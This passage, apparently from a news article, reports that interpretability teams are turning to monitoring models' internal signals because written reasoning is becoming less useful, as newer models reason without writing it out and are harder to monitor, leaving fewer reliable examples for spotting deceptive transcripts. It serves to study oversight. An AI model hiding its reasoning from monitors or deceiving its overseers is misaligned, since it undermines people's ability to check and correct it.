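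These checks may become harder just as developers rely more on internal signals. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now works on monitoring partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers often use written reasoning to decide whether a transcript was deceptive, and without it they will have fewer reliable examples for measuring how often a warning feature is right.
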